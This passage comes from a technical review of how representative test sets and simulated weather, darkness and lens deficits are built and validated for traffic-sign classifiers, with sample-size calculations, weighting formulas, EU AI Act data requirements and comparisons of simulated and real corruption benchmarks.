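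To make a test image, a program draws a time, then a place, then the weather, and finally the deficits and their intensities. It might draw a November morning before sunrise, a country road through a forest, and light rain. It then picks a photograph and applies the deficits in order, first to the sign (greenish dirt, because of the forest), then to the surroundings (darkness and rain), and then to the camera (steam on the lens). Each layer can therefore depend on the ones before it.

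The program also stores simulated sensor readings with typical errors, such as a GPS position that is off by about eight metres. Developers can use these readings to calibrate an uncertainty wrapper.

The main advantage over choosing each deficit separately is that deficits occur together as often as their common causes imply. Suppose that two deficits each affect 10% of images, and that a classifier is wrong on 2% of images with neither deficit, 10% with one and 50% with both. Its overall error rate is about 3.9% if the deficits occur independently and 6.8% if they always occur together.

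| Images with both deficits | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 3.6% |
| 1% (independent) | 3.9% |
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 10% (always together) | 6.8% |

A test set can therefore contain each deficit exactly as often as it occurs on the road and still give an error rate that is wrong by a factor of almost two.

### Describing dependencies with less data

Data on combinations of factors are harder to find than data on single factors. A weather service can easily supply the share of rainy hours, but a table giving the frequencies of five temperature classes for every pairing of four seasons and four times of day already needs 64 independent numbers. Engineers have to revise the table whenever they split a class.

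Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a way to avoid such tables. The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain, with their properties and relations. Engineers state how common each value is on its own (its marginal distribution) and describe dependencies with simple rules or curves. An algorithm then computes a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each factor for every combination of the factors it depends on. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

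When we know how often each condition occurs, a logical rule can sometimes determine how often they occur together. If 20% of hours are cold, it snows in 5% of hours, and snow never falls in warm weather, then 5% of hours must be cold with snow, 15% cold without snow and 80% warm without snow.

Most dependencies are looser. For temperature $T$ and time of day $t$, an engineer might draw a curve $F(t)$ that peaks in the afternoon. Many joint distributions $p$ agree with the stated marginals, and the algorithm picks the one that keeps temperatures closest to the curve on average:

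$$\min_p \sum_{t,T} p(t,T)\,\lvert T - F(t)\rvert$$

This makes the dependency as strong as the marginals allow, which is usually too strong. Wiesbrock therefore adds a noise parameter $\beta$. The algorithm weights each combination by $e^{-\beta d^2}$, where $d$ is its distance from the curve, measured in classes, then rescales the weights until they match the marginals again. The factors are almost independent when $\beta$ is small and become strongly dependent as it grows.

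Suppose an engineer uses this method for the two deficits above, with the rule that they tend to occur together. The deficits coincide in 1% of images with $\beta = 0$, in 5% with $\beta$ at about 1.4, and in 10% without noise. The estimated error rate ranges from 3.9% to 6.8% depending on this one parameter, and the marginals contain no information about it. Wiesbrock points out that developers can check such parameters with correlation tests, but these tests require records of both deficits at the same moments, so the method reduces the data needed to specify the model more than the data needed to verify it.

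Wiesbrock applies it to a railway line with weather, tracks, signals, road crossings, a train and two cars. Many of the distributions are uniform for simplicity, and the approach has yet to be tried in detail on a concrete AI system. There is also no systematic way to decide how fine the classes should be. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing a class until the system fails equally often on all situations within it, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly feasible.

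Both approaches start from expert knowledge of the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition $x$, these functions combine into a degree of membership:

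$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

For example, if two recorded conditions contribute 0.5 and 0.4, the membership is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. A condition belongs to the domain if its membership reaches a threshold. Developers set this threshold on separate data so that it wrongly excludes only a small, documented share of genuine conditions. If developers also have examples from outside the domain, the algorithm narrows the functions until all of those examples fall below the threshold.

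This method finds the boundary of the operating domain, but not how often each condition occurs within it. It merges near-identical records before drawing the boundary, so a fog bank that the fleet crossed a thousand times has the same influence as one it crossed once. A developer can use the result to find test images outside the domain, but needs other data to decide whether fog should make up 1% or 10% of the test set. The domain would also omit night driving if the fleet had never driven at night.

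### Correcting a known mismatch

If a test set has the wrong proportions but the correct proportions are known, a developer can correct the result by weighting. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with these weights both testers get 90.7%.

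In general, let $\pi_c$ be the share of condition $c$ in operation, $n_c$ the number of independent test images of that condition and $\hat A_c$ the measured accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy in operation is

$$\hat A = \sum_c \pi_c \hat A_c$$

and, if the shares are exactly right, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A) = \sum_c \pi_c^2\, \frac{A_c(1 - A_c)}{n_c}$$

where $A_c$ is the true accuracy. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

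The second formula shows why a representative test set gives imprecise estimates for rare conditions. In the example with four conditions, 10,000 representative images include only 100 with a steamed-up lens. A measured accuracy of 60% on these is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A developer can instead oversample, which means testing more images of rare conditions than their share in operation, and then weight the results by that share.

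| Test images: clear, rain, darkness, steam | Margin on accuracy in operation | Margin on accuracy under steam |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000, 1,200, 700, 100 (representative) | ±0.38 points | ±9.6 points |
| 2,500 of each | ±0.47 points | ±1.9 points |
| 4,000, 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 | ±0.40 points | ±2.1 points |
| 6,300, 2,020, 1,405, 275 (best for the average) | ±0.35 points | ±5.8 points |

The design with 4,000 clear images and 2,000 of each other kind is almost as precise on average as the representative one, and it has 20 times as many images with steam. The equal mix estimates the accuracy in operation about as precisely as 6,500 representative images would. The calculation for weighted conformal prediction gave a lower figure, 3,800, because it assumed that results vary equally in all conditions. Here they vary least on clear images, which are the only kind underrepresented in the equal mix.

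Oversampled images have to resemble the operational images they represent. Suppose 40% of steamed images in operation are also dark, and the classifier misclassifies 30% of steamed images in daylight and 55% in darkness. The error rate under steam is then 40%. If the developer adds steam to randomly chosen images, of which only 7% are dark, the measured error rate is about 32%. The developer should therefore fix the rare condition and draw all other conditions from their distribution given the rare one. Jöckel and Kläs planned this use of their framework but had not implemented it in 2019. Wiesbrock's model allows it because the model is a Bayesian network, from which one can compute such conditional distributions.

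The margins in the table also assume that the shares $\pi_c$ are correct. If steam affects 3% of images instead of 1%, with correspondingly fewer clear images, the true error rate is 0.76 points higher than the estimate, which exceeds every margin in the middle column. If the developer estimates all the shares from 1,000 independent moments of driving, the margin for the third design grows from 0.40 to about 0.52 points. The developer could reduce this additional uncertainty by logging the conditions on more drives, but not by collecting more test images.

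If the test set contains no steamed images, weighting cannot correct for their absence, but the developer can still calculate a range for the error rate in operation. The other three conditions contribute 3.85 points and steam can add between 0 and 1 point, so the error rate lies between 3.85% and 4.85%, apart from sampling error. This range may be narrow enough to estimate the average error rate, but it provides no information about the error rate in steam.

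### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below $p$. By the same calculation as for the error-free leaves of an uncertainty wrapper, the number of error-free tests needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Claim | Independent tests without an error |
|---|---|
| The classifier is wrong on fewer than 1% of steamed images | 300 |
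| It misses fewer than 0.2% of stop signs | 1,500 |
| The taxiway warning analysed by Pai fails on fewer than 2 in 10,000 approaches | 15,000 |
| A train's detector misses fewer than one in a million people on the track | 3 million |

The first claim needs 300 images with steam, so a developer who relies on random drives would need about 30,000 images in all. Even with no errors on their 392 test signs, Groß and colleagues could not support a claim of an error rate below about 0.8%, however many weather settings they applied to each sign.

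The rule also gives the size of the smallest test that can succeed, but a good classifier may well fail a test that small. A classifier that misses 0.1% of stop signs has a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 signs without an error. A larger test can allow some errors. A formula that Wiesbrock takes from standard statistics gives a size of about 15,700 signs for a test that this classifier would pass with 95% probability and a classifier that misses 0.2% would pass with 5% probability.

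Pai arrives at 26,393 independent, representative samples for the taxiway system. The chosen design requires at least 6 detections in 12 images. The system then meets its safety limit if it misses the sign in at most 12.4% of images, and Pai requires at most 10% in testing to leave a margin. The sample size follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a measured rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

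$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.012, half the margin, and $\delta$ is 0.001, the accepted probability of a larger difference. The inequality holds for any error rate, so it can require more samples than necessary. For a miss rate near 10%, an ordinary binomial calculation requires only about 6,800. Both calculations assume that the samples come from the distribution the system will meet in operation.

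In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues show how imperfect data and unforeseen use tighten the requirements. In their example, a car may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, and the developer must show this at 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 representative images of stop signs, the classifier must miss fewer than 149.

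They then allow for use outside the intended scope, for example after a car has crossed into France. If this happens with probability $p_{oos}$, and the classifier in the worst case always fails there, the probability of an unnoticed miss is at most

$$p_{test}(1 - p_{oos} - p_{detect}) + p_{oos}$$

where $p_{test}$ is the upper bound from the test and $p_{detect}$ is the share of misses that a monitor is certain to flag. The table shows how large $p_{test}$ may be. In the last column, one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label could hide a miss.

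| What the calculation includes | Allowed with perfect labels | Allowed with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor that flags at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A GPS check that detects about half of the use outside the scope | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Each row includes the measures above it. If wrong labels are the only complication, the classifier may miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149. At error rates this low, a few wrong labels can matter as much as a sizeable error in the share of rain. A developer who creates rainy images by augmentation has an advantage because the original label carries over, but any mistake in that label then appears in every copy.

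### Where a claim of representativeness can fail

A test set can match operation on every listed condition and still omit others. Jöckel and Kläs's list includes snow, stickers, faded colours, shadows and physical damage. None of these is among the nine deficits that Groß and colleagues later added to their images, so these conditions appear in the test set only as often as they occur in the original photographs.

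A developer can put an upper limit on how often unlisted deficits occur by inspecting unfiltered images from service. If reviewers look at one random image from each of 3,000 separate drives and find no unlisted deficit, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that such deficits affect fewer than 0.1% of images. Unlisted deficits could then raise the overall error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. This check works only for deficits that people can see, and some changes that hardly affect human vision, such as pixel noise, can mislead a network.

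Expert estimates are easier to test than omissions. A developer can repeat the weighting with the lowest and highest plausible share of dirty signs and report both results. Logs from ordinary drives can narrow the range. About 1,600 independent moments are enough to tell whether steam is present 1% or 2% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. These logs don't need traffic sign labels, so they cost much less than more test images. But frames from one drive are not independent, so the developer needs roughly 1,600 drives. Combinations of deficits are much harder to check than single deficits, because most are too rare to appear in a log of this size.

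Jöckel and Kläs acknowledge a related gap in their own framework. In 2019 they had not calibrated the intensity of the deficits on real data, so it was unclear, for instance, which setting best corresponded to 4 mm of rain. A test set could therefore have the right share of rainy images but show the wrong amount of rain in them.

Test images with simulated weather still show signs that a team filmed in 2010, with the camera, viewing angles and backgrounds of those drives. In the published procedure, the program also picks the photograph at random, independently of the situation it has drawn, so motion blur from motorway speeds can end up on a stop sign, and forest dirt on a sign from a town street. Sorting the photographs by road type before drawing one would fix this if the collection includes enough signs from each road type. Some original images are already blurred or low in contrast,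 so adding these deficits at their full natural rate would make them too common. Jöckel and Kläs therefore recommend leaving out any deficit that the collection already contains at a realistic rate.

Finally, the road changes after release. Germany may redesign its stop sign, and new kinds of buildings and vehicles will appear in the background. Kläs and colleagues therefore treat the probability of use outside the scope as increasing over time, and estimate it from fleet data, past changes to signs and expert judgement. Their figure of 0.05% applies to one point in time. If the probability reached 0.2% and no monitor detected such use, it would exhaust the allowance, and even a classifier with no test errors would miss the target.

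A change in how often known conditions occur, such as after an expansion to a rainier region, is less serious because a developer who has stored the test results by condition can reweight them.

### What the law and standards ask of data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires representative data for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it sets no numerical standard, such as a sample size, confidence level or permitted deviation from the operating distribution. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". They must also have appropriate statistical properties and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate.

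The article also covers training data, but providers may meet its criteria with a combination of datasets. It may therefore allow a training set augmented with a large surplus of steamed images alongside a test set that represents road conditions, although it does not address that case explicitly.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products under the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mention delays in the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply. Until those standards appear,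 each provider has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means.

Article 10 does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I. Under the amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few other articles of the Act apply to them. Section B included motor vehicles, railways and civil aviation when the Act was adopted in 2024, so a traffic-sign classifier in a car falls mainly under vehicle law. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, so a camera that stops an industrial machine when a person approaches now falls mainly under machinery law.

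The more specific document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of their AI that also covers the quality and completeness of data. It was still in preparation when Kläs and colleagues wrote in 2022, and ISO published it in December 2024.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the operational design domain concept to any AI-based system. Pai considers a careful description of how often each input occurs to be a key requirement when defining such a domain. However, the aviation guidance available in 2025 did not explain how to turn a safety limit into a performance requirement for a learned model, and the industry was still preparing its own guidelines.

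## Whether simulated deficits predict errors under real ones

Test images with rendered deficits can differ from operation in two ways. The deficits may occur in the wrong proportions, or they may look wrong. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of condition $c$ in operation and $E_c$ the classifier's error rate on real images of it, and let $\tilde\pi_c$ and $\tilde E_c$ be the same quantities for the rendered test set. The error rate in the test then differs from the one in operation by

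$$\sum_c \tilde\pi_c \tilde E_c - \sum_c \pi_c E_c = \sum_c (\tilde\pi_c - \pi_c)\,\tilde E_c + \sum_c \pi_c\,(\tilde E_c - E_c)$$

Better proportions reduce the first sum but leave the second unchanged. Suppose the classifier from the invented example misreads 10% of real images with rain, 15% of those taken in darkness and 40% of those with steam, but only 5%, 8% and 10% of the corresponding rendered images, because the rendering leaves more of the sign visible. A rendered test set with the right proportions then gives an error rate of 2.86%, while the rate on real images is 4.25%. Adding more rendered images would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this difference.

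### One program for training and testing

The second mismatch is hardest to notice when one program renders the deficits for both training and testing. Jöckel and Seifert, writing for Fraunhofer IESE, warn that if a program adds rain as the same vertical lines in every image, a network may learn the line pattern. Real drops vary in length, and the wind changes their direction. If the test images contain the same lines, the network will do well on them, and its score will seem to show that it can read signs in rain. This worry is realistic because the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of pixel noise did little better than guessing on another kind that looks similar to people.

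An invented comparison shows what such a test can hide.

| Training images | Error under rendered steam | Error under real steam |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 45% | 48% |
| Clear and rendered steam | 10% | 30% |

Rendered steam is a good substitute for real steam when a developer tests the first network, but tests with it miss two thirds of the second network's errors. The augmentation still reduced the error under real steam from 48% to 30%. A developer without images with real steam could render the test deficits with a second, independently written program. A much higher error rate than with the first program would suggest that the network had learned the first program's artefacts. A similar error rate would be less informative, because both programs may leave out the same feature of real steam.

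Groß and colleagues used one framework to augment their training, calibration and test images, so their uncertainty wrapper gives upper bounds on the error rate under rendered deficits. If real steam caused three times as many errors as rendered steam, the wrapper could be badly overconfident under real steam, and their test would not reveal it. They expect their results to hold for natural images because the augmentations have a "high degree of realism" and because other studies report improvements of similar size. The second reason supports their finding that combining several views of a sign reduces errors, but it does not support a specific bound such as 0.72%. In 2019, the framework's developers, who also co-wrote this study, listed comparing rendered deficits with natural ones as future work. The 2023 paper does not include that comparison.

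Haze illustrates how a convincing picture can still be wrong. Mohamed and Huang base their simulated fog on Koschmieder's law, a standard formula for how fog changes the brightness of a pixel:

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $J$ is the pixel's brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the density of the fog. This is the same kind of blend that Jöckel and colleagues use for their deficits, except that the opacity grows with distance. With a visibility of about 100 metres ($\beta = 0.03$ per metre), the fog's opacity is 83% for a sign 60 metres away and 45% for one 20 metres away, so the haze on a sign should thin as the car approaches. Groß and colleagues varied only motion blur and artificial backlight within a series and kept the other deficits constant. If their haze did not thin, the errors within a series may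 depend on one another differently than they do on the road, which would affect the benefit of voting and the uncertainty of the result.

### A traffic-sign collection with rendered weather

The public collection *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) can be used to test whether simulated scenes resemble filmed ones, but it doesn't offer the missing comparison between simulated and real deficits. It contains 2.2 million images of 14 types of traffic sign. The "real" images come from video filmed in Belgium and the "unreal" ones from a game engine, but the team added the rain, snow, haze, darkness and dirt to both with Adobe After Effects, a video-editing program.

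The same applies to *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), which covers the full video frames from which Temel and colleagues cut their signs. It finds a high correlation between detectors' performance in filmed and simulated scenes, but its conclusion that simulators can predict robustness in similar real situations is too strong for deficits.

Results in CURE-TSR suggest that the effect of a simulated deficit can depend heavily on how it is rendered. Even severe darkening lowered accuracy by only a few per cent, because Temel and colleagues normalised the brightness of every image before classifying it, which largely undoes uniform darkening. Normalisation cannot remove the noise, blur and headlight glare of a real night photograph, and real night images were the hardest for the object detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested.

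The other result is that accuracy in haze rose when Temel and colleagues added 3,080 game-engine images to the training data, covering every deficit except haze. It rose for six of the seven methods they tested, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They attribute this to the haze effect being made of smoothing, exposure, brightness and contrast operations, some of which the blur and overexposure effects also use. If so, a network could prepare for rendered haze by learning these operations, which would help less with real haze. But the average gain was similar for haze (2.2 points), darkness (2.1) and rain (2.8), so the greater variety of scenes may explain all three.

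### Judging realism by eye and by measurement

Researchers often ask people whether rendered weather looks real. In *Into the Fog* (2024), 48 viewers rated a new fog simulation 12 to 29% more realistic than earlier methods, depending on whether the fog was patchy or even. Mohamed and Huang's raters preferred the new fog to an established simulation in 93% of 440 comparisons. Yet a detector trained first on this fog and then on real fog at the usual learning rate did worse than one trained only on real fog. Mohamed and Huang attribute this to biases the detector picked up from the synthetic images. At ten times that learning rate, it overcame them and scored up to 0.0117 higher in mean average precision than the detector trained only on real fog. The detector had evidently learned something from the rendered fog that does not apply to real fog, even though people found the images convincing.

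Measuring the images is a stricter check. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, uses two appearance statistics for rain and two for snow. At every simulated severity, their values must fall within the middle 80% of those found in real photographs of that weather. According to the paper, passing this check does not show whether the models' robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

*SynFog* (2024) reproduces a real fog chamber, with its lights, objects and camera, as a virtual model. As the fog dispersed, the researchers photographed the chamber every second and measured the fog's density with a laser. The colours in their simulation changed with density in the same way as in the photographs, whereas those from the standard scattering model did not. But matching colours do not guarantee that a classifier will make the same errors on simulated images as on real ones.

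### A test with real and simulated weather

In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg of the car supplier Continental compared how real and simulated weather affect classification, localisation and confidence. They cut single objects from seven classes, including traffic signs, cars and pedestrians, out of images in BDD100K, a collection of US driving scenes. For real bad weather, they used 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians from the Canadian CADC collection, mostly in snow. For simulated weather, they used the public software library imgaug to add rain and fog at two strengths to their 4,867 ordinary test images.

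The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three networks tested. Overlap measures how well the predicted box around an object matches the correct one (1 is perfect). The Brier score here sums the squared differences for all classes, so it cannot be compared with the wrappers' scores.

| Test images | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
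| Ordinary | 94.8% | 1.1% | 0.082 | 0.858 |
| Real bad weather (2 classes) | 92.8% | 1.0% | 0.110 | 0.815 |
| Simulated light fog | 91.2% | 1.7% | 0.135 | 0.836 |
| Simulated light rain | 85.0% | 1.9% | 0.206 | 0.823 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 83.0% | 3.3% | 0.246 | 0.784 |
| Simulated heavy rain | 72.9% | 3.2% | 0.371 | 0.769 |

Real weather lowered accuracy by about two points and simulated heavy rain by 22, but this does not prove that the simulated rain was too severe, because the real images mostly show snow and the simulated ones show rain and fog. The training data contained 1,950 real images with snow and 1,896 with rain, but only 36 with fog. The real-weather test also covered only two classes, on which the network was 95.1% accurate in ordinary images.

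The results show that a developer may not be able to match simulated weather to real weather just by adjusting the strength of a filter. For classification, the real weather was milder than every simulated condition, but for localisation it was harsher than light fog or light rain. A different camera may explain part of this, since overlap also fell to 0.832 on German images from the KITTI collection, which Diet and colleagues used to test a change of recording equipment and location.

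Simulated weather can also favour a different method than real weather does. Diet and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. It raised accuracy from 92.8% to 93.6% in real weather but lowered it from 72.9% to 69.7% in simulated heavy rain. Calibration error rose from 1.0% to 1.5% in real weather but fell from 1.9% to 1.2% in simulated light rain. The differences in real weather are small enough to be due to chance. An ensemble of five networks was more accurate than a single network in every condition, real or simulated, so clearer advantages may carry over to real weather.

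### Predicting which model is more robust

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether models that resist synthetic changes also resist natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Since better models tend to do better on every test set, they fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones, and defined effective robustness as the difference between actual and predicted accuracy:

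$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Among models with special robustness training or additional data, average accuracy on synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs, and explained about 6% of its variation. For accuracy under deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average did, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to new datasets.

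The results from Taori and colleagues are good evidence against treating a corruption score as a general measure of robustness. They have less bearing on traffic signs in the rain, because none of the natural changes tested was weather. Errors under simulated fog could still predict errors in real fog even if they don't predict errors on newly collected photographs. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that carefully selected corruptions predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do.

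The correlation is higher for real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares segmentation models' scores under the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich with their scores on ACDC's real images of bad weather and night. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street scenes.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
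|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name does not reliably indicate which real condition it represents. The low figure for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption lightens images instead of darkening them.

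Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute when comparing models. But they correlate the scores themselves instead of effective robustness, so some of the agreement probably arises because better models do better on both synthetic and real corruptions. A correlation also doesn't measure how far simulated error rates are from real ones. If every model made three times as many errors in real snow as in simulated snow, the correlation would be perfect, but a developer who relied on the simulation would underestimate the error rate by a factor of three. Finally, the models had not trained on these corruptions, so the result does not apply to a network like the one in the traffic-sign study, which had trained on the same deficits it was tested on.

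### Weather from image generators

Image generators could replace hand-written effects, but they introduce other errors. Jöckel and Seifert asked ChatGPT 4o, which had access to the image generator DALL-E 3, to add deficits to a traffic-sign photograph. Rain and haze looked acceptable, and the model could vary the strength and direction of the rain. But for darkness and backlight it changed the brightness of the whole image, although headlights at night make a sign much brighter than its background, and a sign with the light behind it should look darker. The motion blur had no direction, and dirt and steam had no visible effect. When they asked for darkness, dirt and steam together, the model replaced the background with a grey gradient.

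The trial was small and judged by eye, and newer generators have since replaced both models. The studies of Instruct Pix2Pix and *FrozenDrive* report conflicting results on the benefit at night, and both measured only whether generated images are useful for training. Images that are useful for training can still give a wrong error rate when a developer tests with them, as in the invented example with steam.

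A generator may also redraw the sign itself. If it turns a blurred 30 into an 80, the original label is no longer correct, and the correct answer of 80 is scored as an error. Most GTSRB images are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, so a small change can be enough to alter what the sign says. Conventional augmentation avoids this problem because the developer controls which pixels change and by how much.

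The shared-renderer problem can get worse when a developer uses generated images both to find weaknesses and to correct them. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose doing this for automated driving. The developer uses generated test images to find where a model performs poorly, adds more generated images to the training data, and retests the model. If the generator draws fog badly, the developer may find a weakness in unrealistic fog, correct it and conclude that the model has improved, while its performance in real fog stays the same. Moustafa and colleagues recognise that models trained only on synthetic images may not generalise to real ones, and they recommend mixing both in training, but the final test would need real images too.

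### Comparing the same scenes

In a sound validation, the developer photographs the same signs in clear conditions and with a real deficit, then adds a simulated deficit of the same measured strength to the clear photographs. The developer runs the classifier on the real and simulated versions of each scene and compares both the error rates and which scenes are misclassified. Two renderers could each match the real deficit's error rate, for example 10% on 1,000 scenes, and still differ in which scenes are misclassified.

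| Classifier's result | Renderer A | Renderer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both the real and the rendered image | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong only on the real image | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong only on the rendered image | 20 | 90 |
| Right on both | 880 | 810 |

The classifier's failures under renderer B coincide with its real failures no more often than chance. Renderer B gives the right average error rate for this classifier, possibly by luck, but it cannot help a developer identify which signs are hard to read in rain. The match between error rates is also less certain for renderer B, because the 95% margin on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for renderer A.

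Some signs are hard to read in any weather, so the classifier's errors on simulated images would overlap with its errors on real ones even if the renderer were poor. The developer should therefore also do a separate analysis of the signs that the classifier reads correctly in clear conditions. Two photographs of one sign in the same rain can give different results, so the developer also needs a second set of real photographs to measure how much overlap is achievable.

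Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, also compare errors instead of appearance. They count a synthetic image as faithful if the model's result on it raises the same safety concerns as its result on at least one real image with the same description. Missing a nearby pedestrian raises a concern, for example, but missing one 200 metres from a slow car may not. In their experiments, adjusting an image generator to this criterion made its images reproduce more of the model's real safety problems, and the best settings were not necessarily those that made the images most similar to real ones. However, the criterion is less strict than comparing matched photographs, because it requires agreement with only one real image. If a classifier misreads some real photographs of a stop sign in rain and reads others correctly, either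 result on the rendered image would count as faithful.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) comes close to providing such pairs. It contains 4,006 images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness in Switzerland, matched by GPS to images of the same routes in clear daylight. Cars and pedestrians move between the two drives, but traffic signs stay where they are, so the pairs suit sign recognition better than most tasks. The labels treat all signs as one class, so anyone using the pairs for sign recognition would have to add the type of each sign.

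The pairs have other limitations. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it in clear weather and at night, so the windscreen may account for some of the difference. They also kept only intense conditions and recorded each separately, so the images cannot validate simulations of light drizzle or of the combined deficits in the traffic-sign study. Without visibility measurements, a developer does not know how much fog to render, and *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives the lack of such data as a reason for testing with synthetic fog.

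A fog chamber provides that measurement. The chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, described in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), produces fog with small or large droplets and continuously measures visibility. In the experiments, visibility ranged from 10 to 60 metres. The chamber is 30 metres long, so it can test only the last part of a car's approach to a sign.

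Deficits on the lens are easier to validate because a team does not have to wait for the weather. It can photograph a sign with a clean lens, then steam up or dirty the lens and photograph the sign again from the same position. To measure the effect of using the same renderer for training and test data, the team should render the deficit onto the clean photo and test two networks on the real and rendered images, one trained with rendered deficits and one without. If only the network trained with rendered deficits makes many more errors on the real images than on the rendered ones, it has probably learned the renderer's artefacts.
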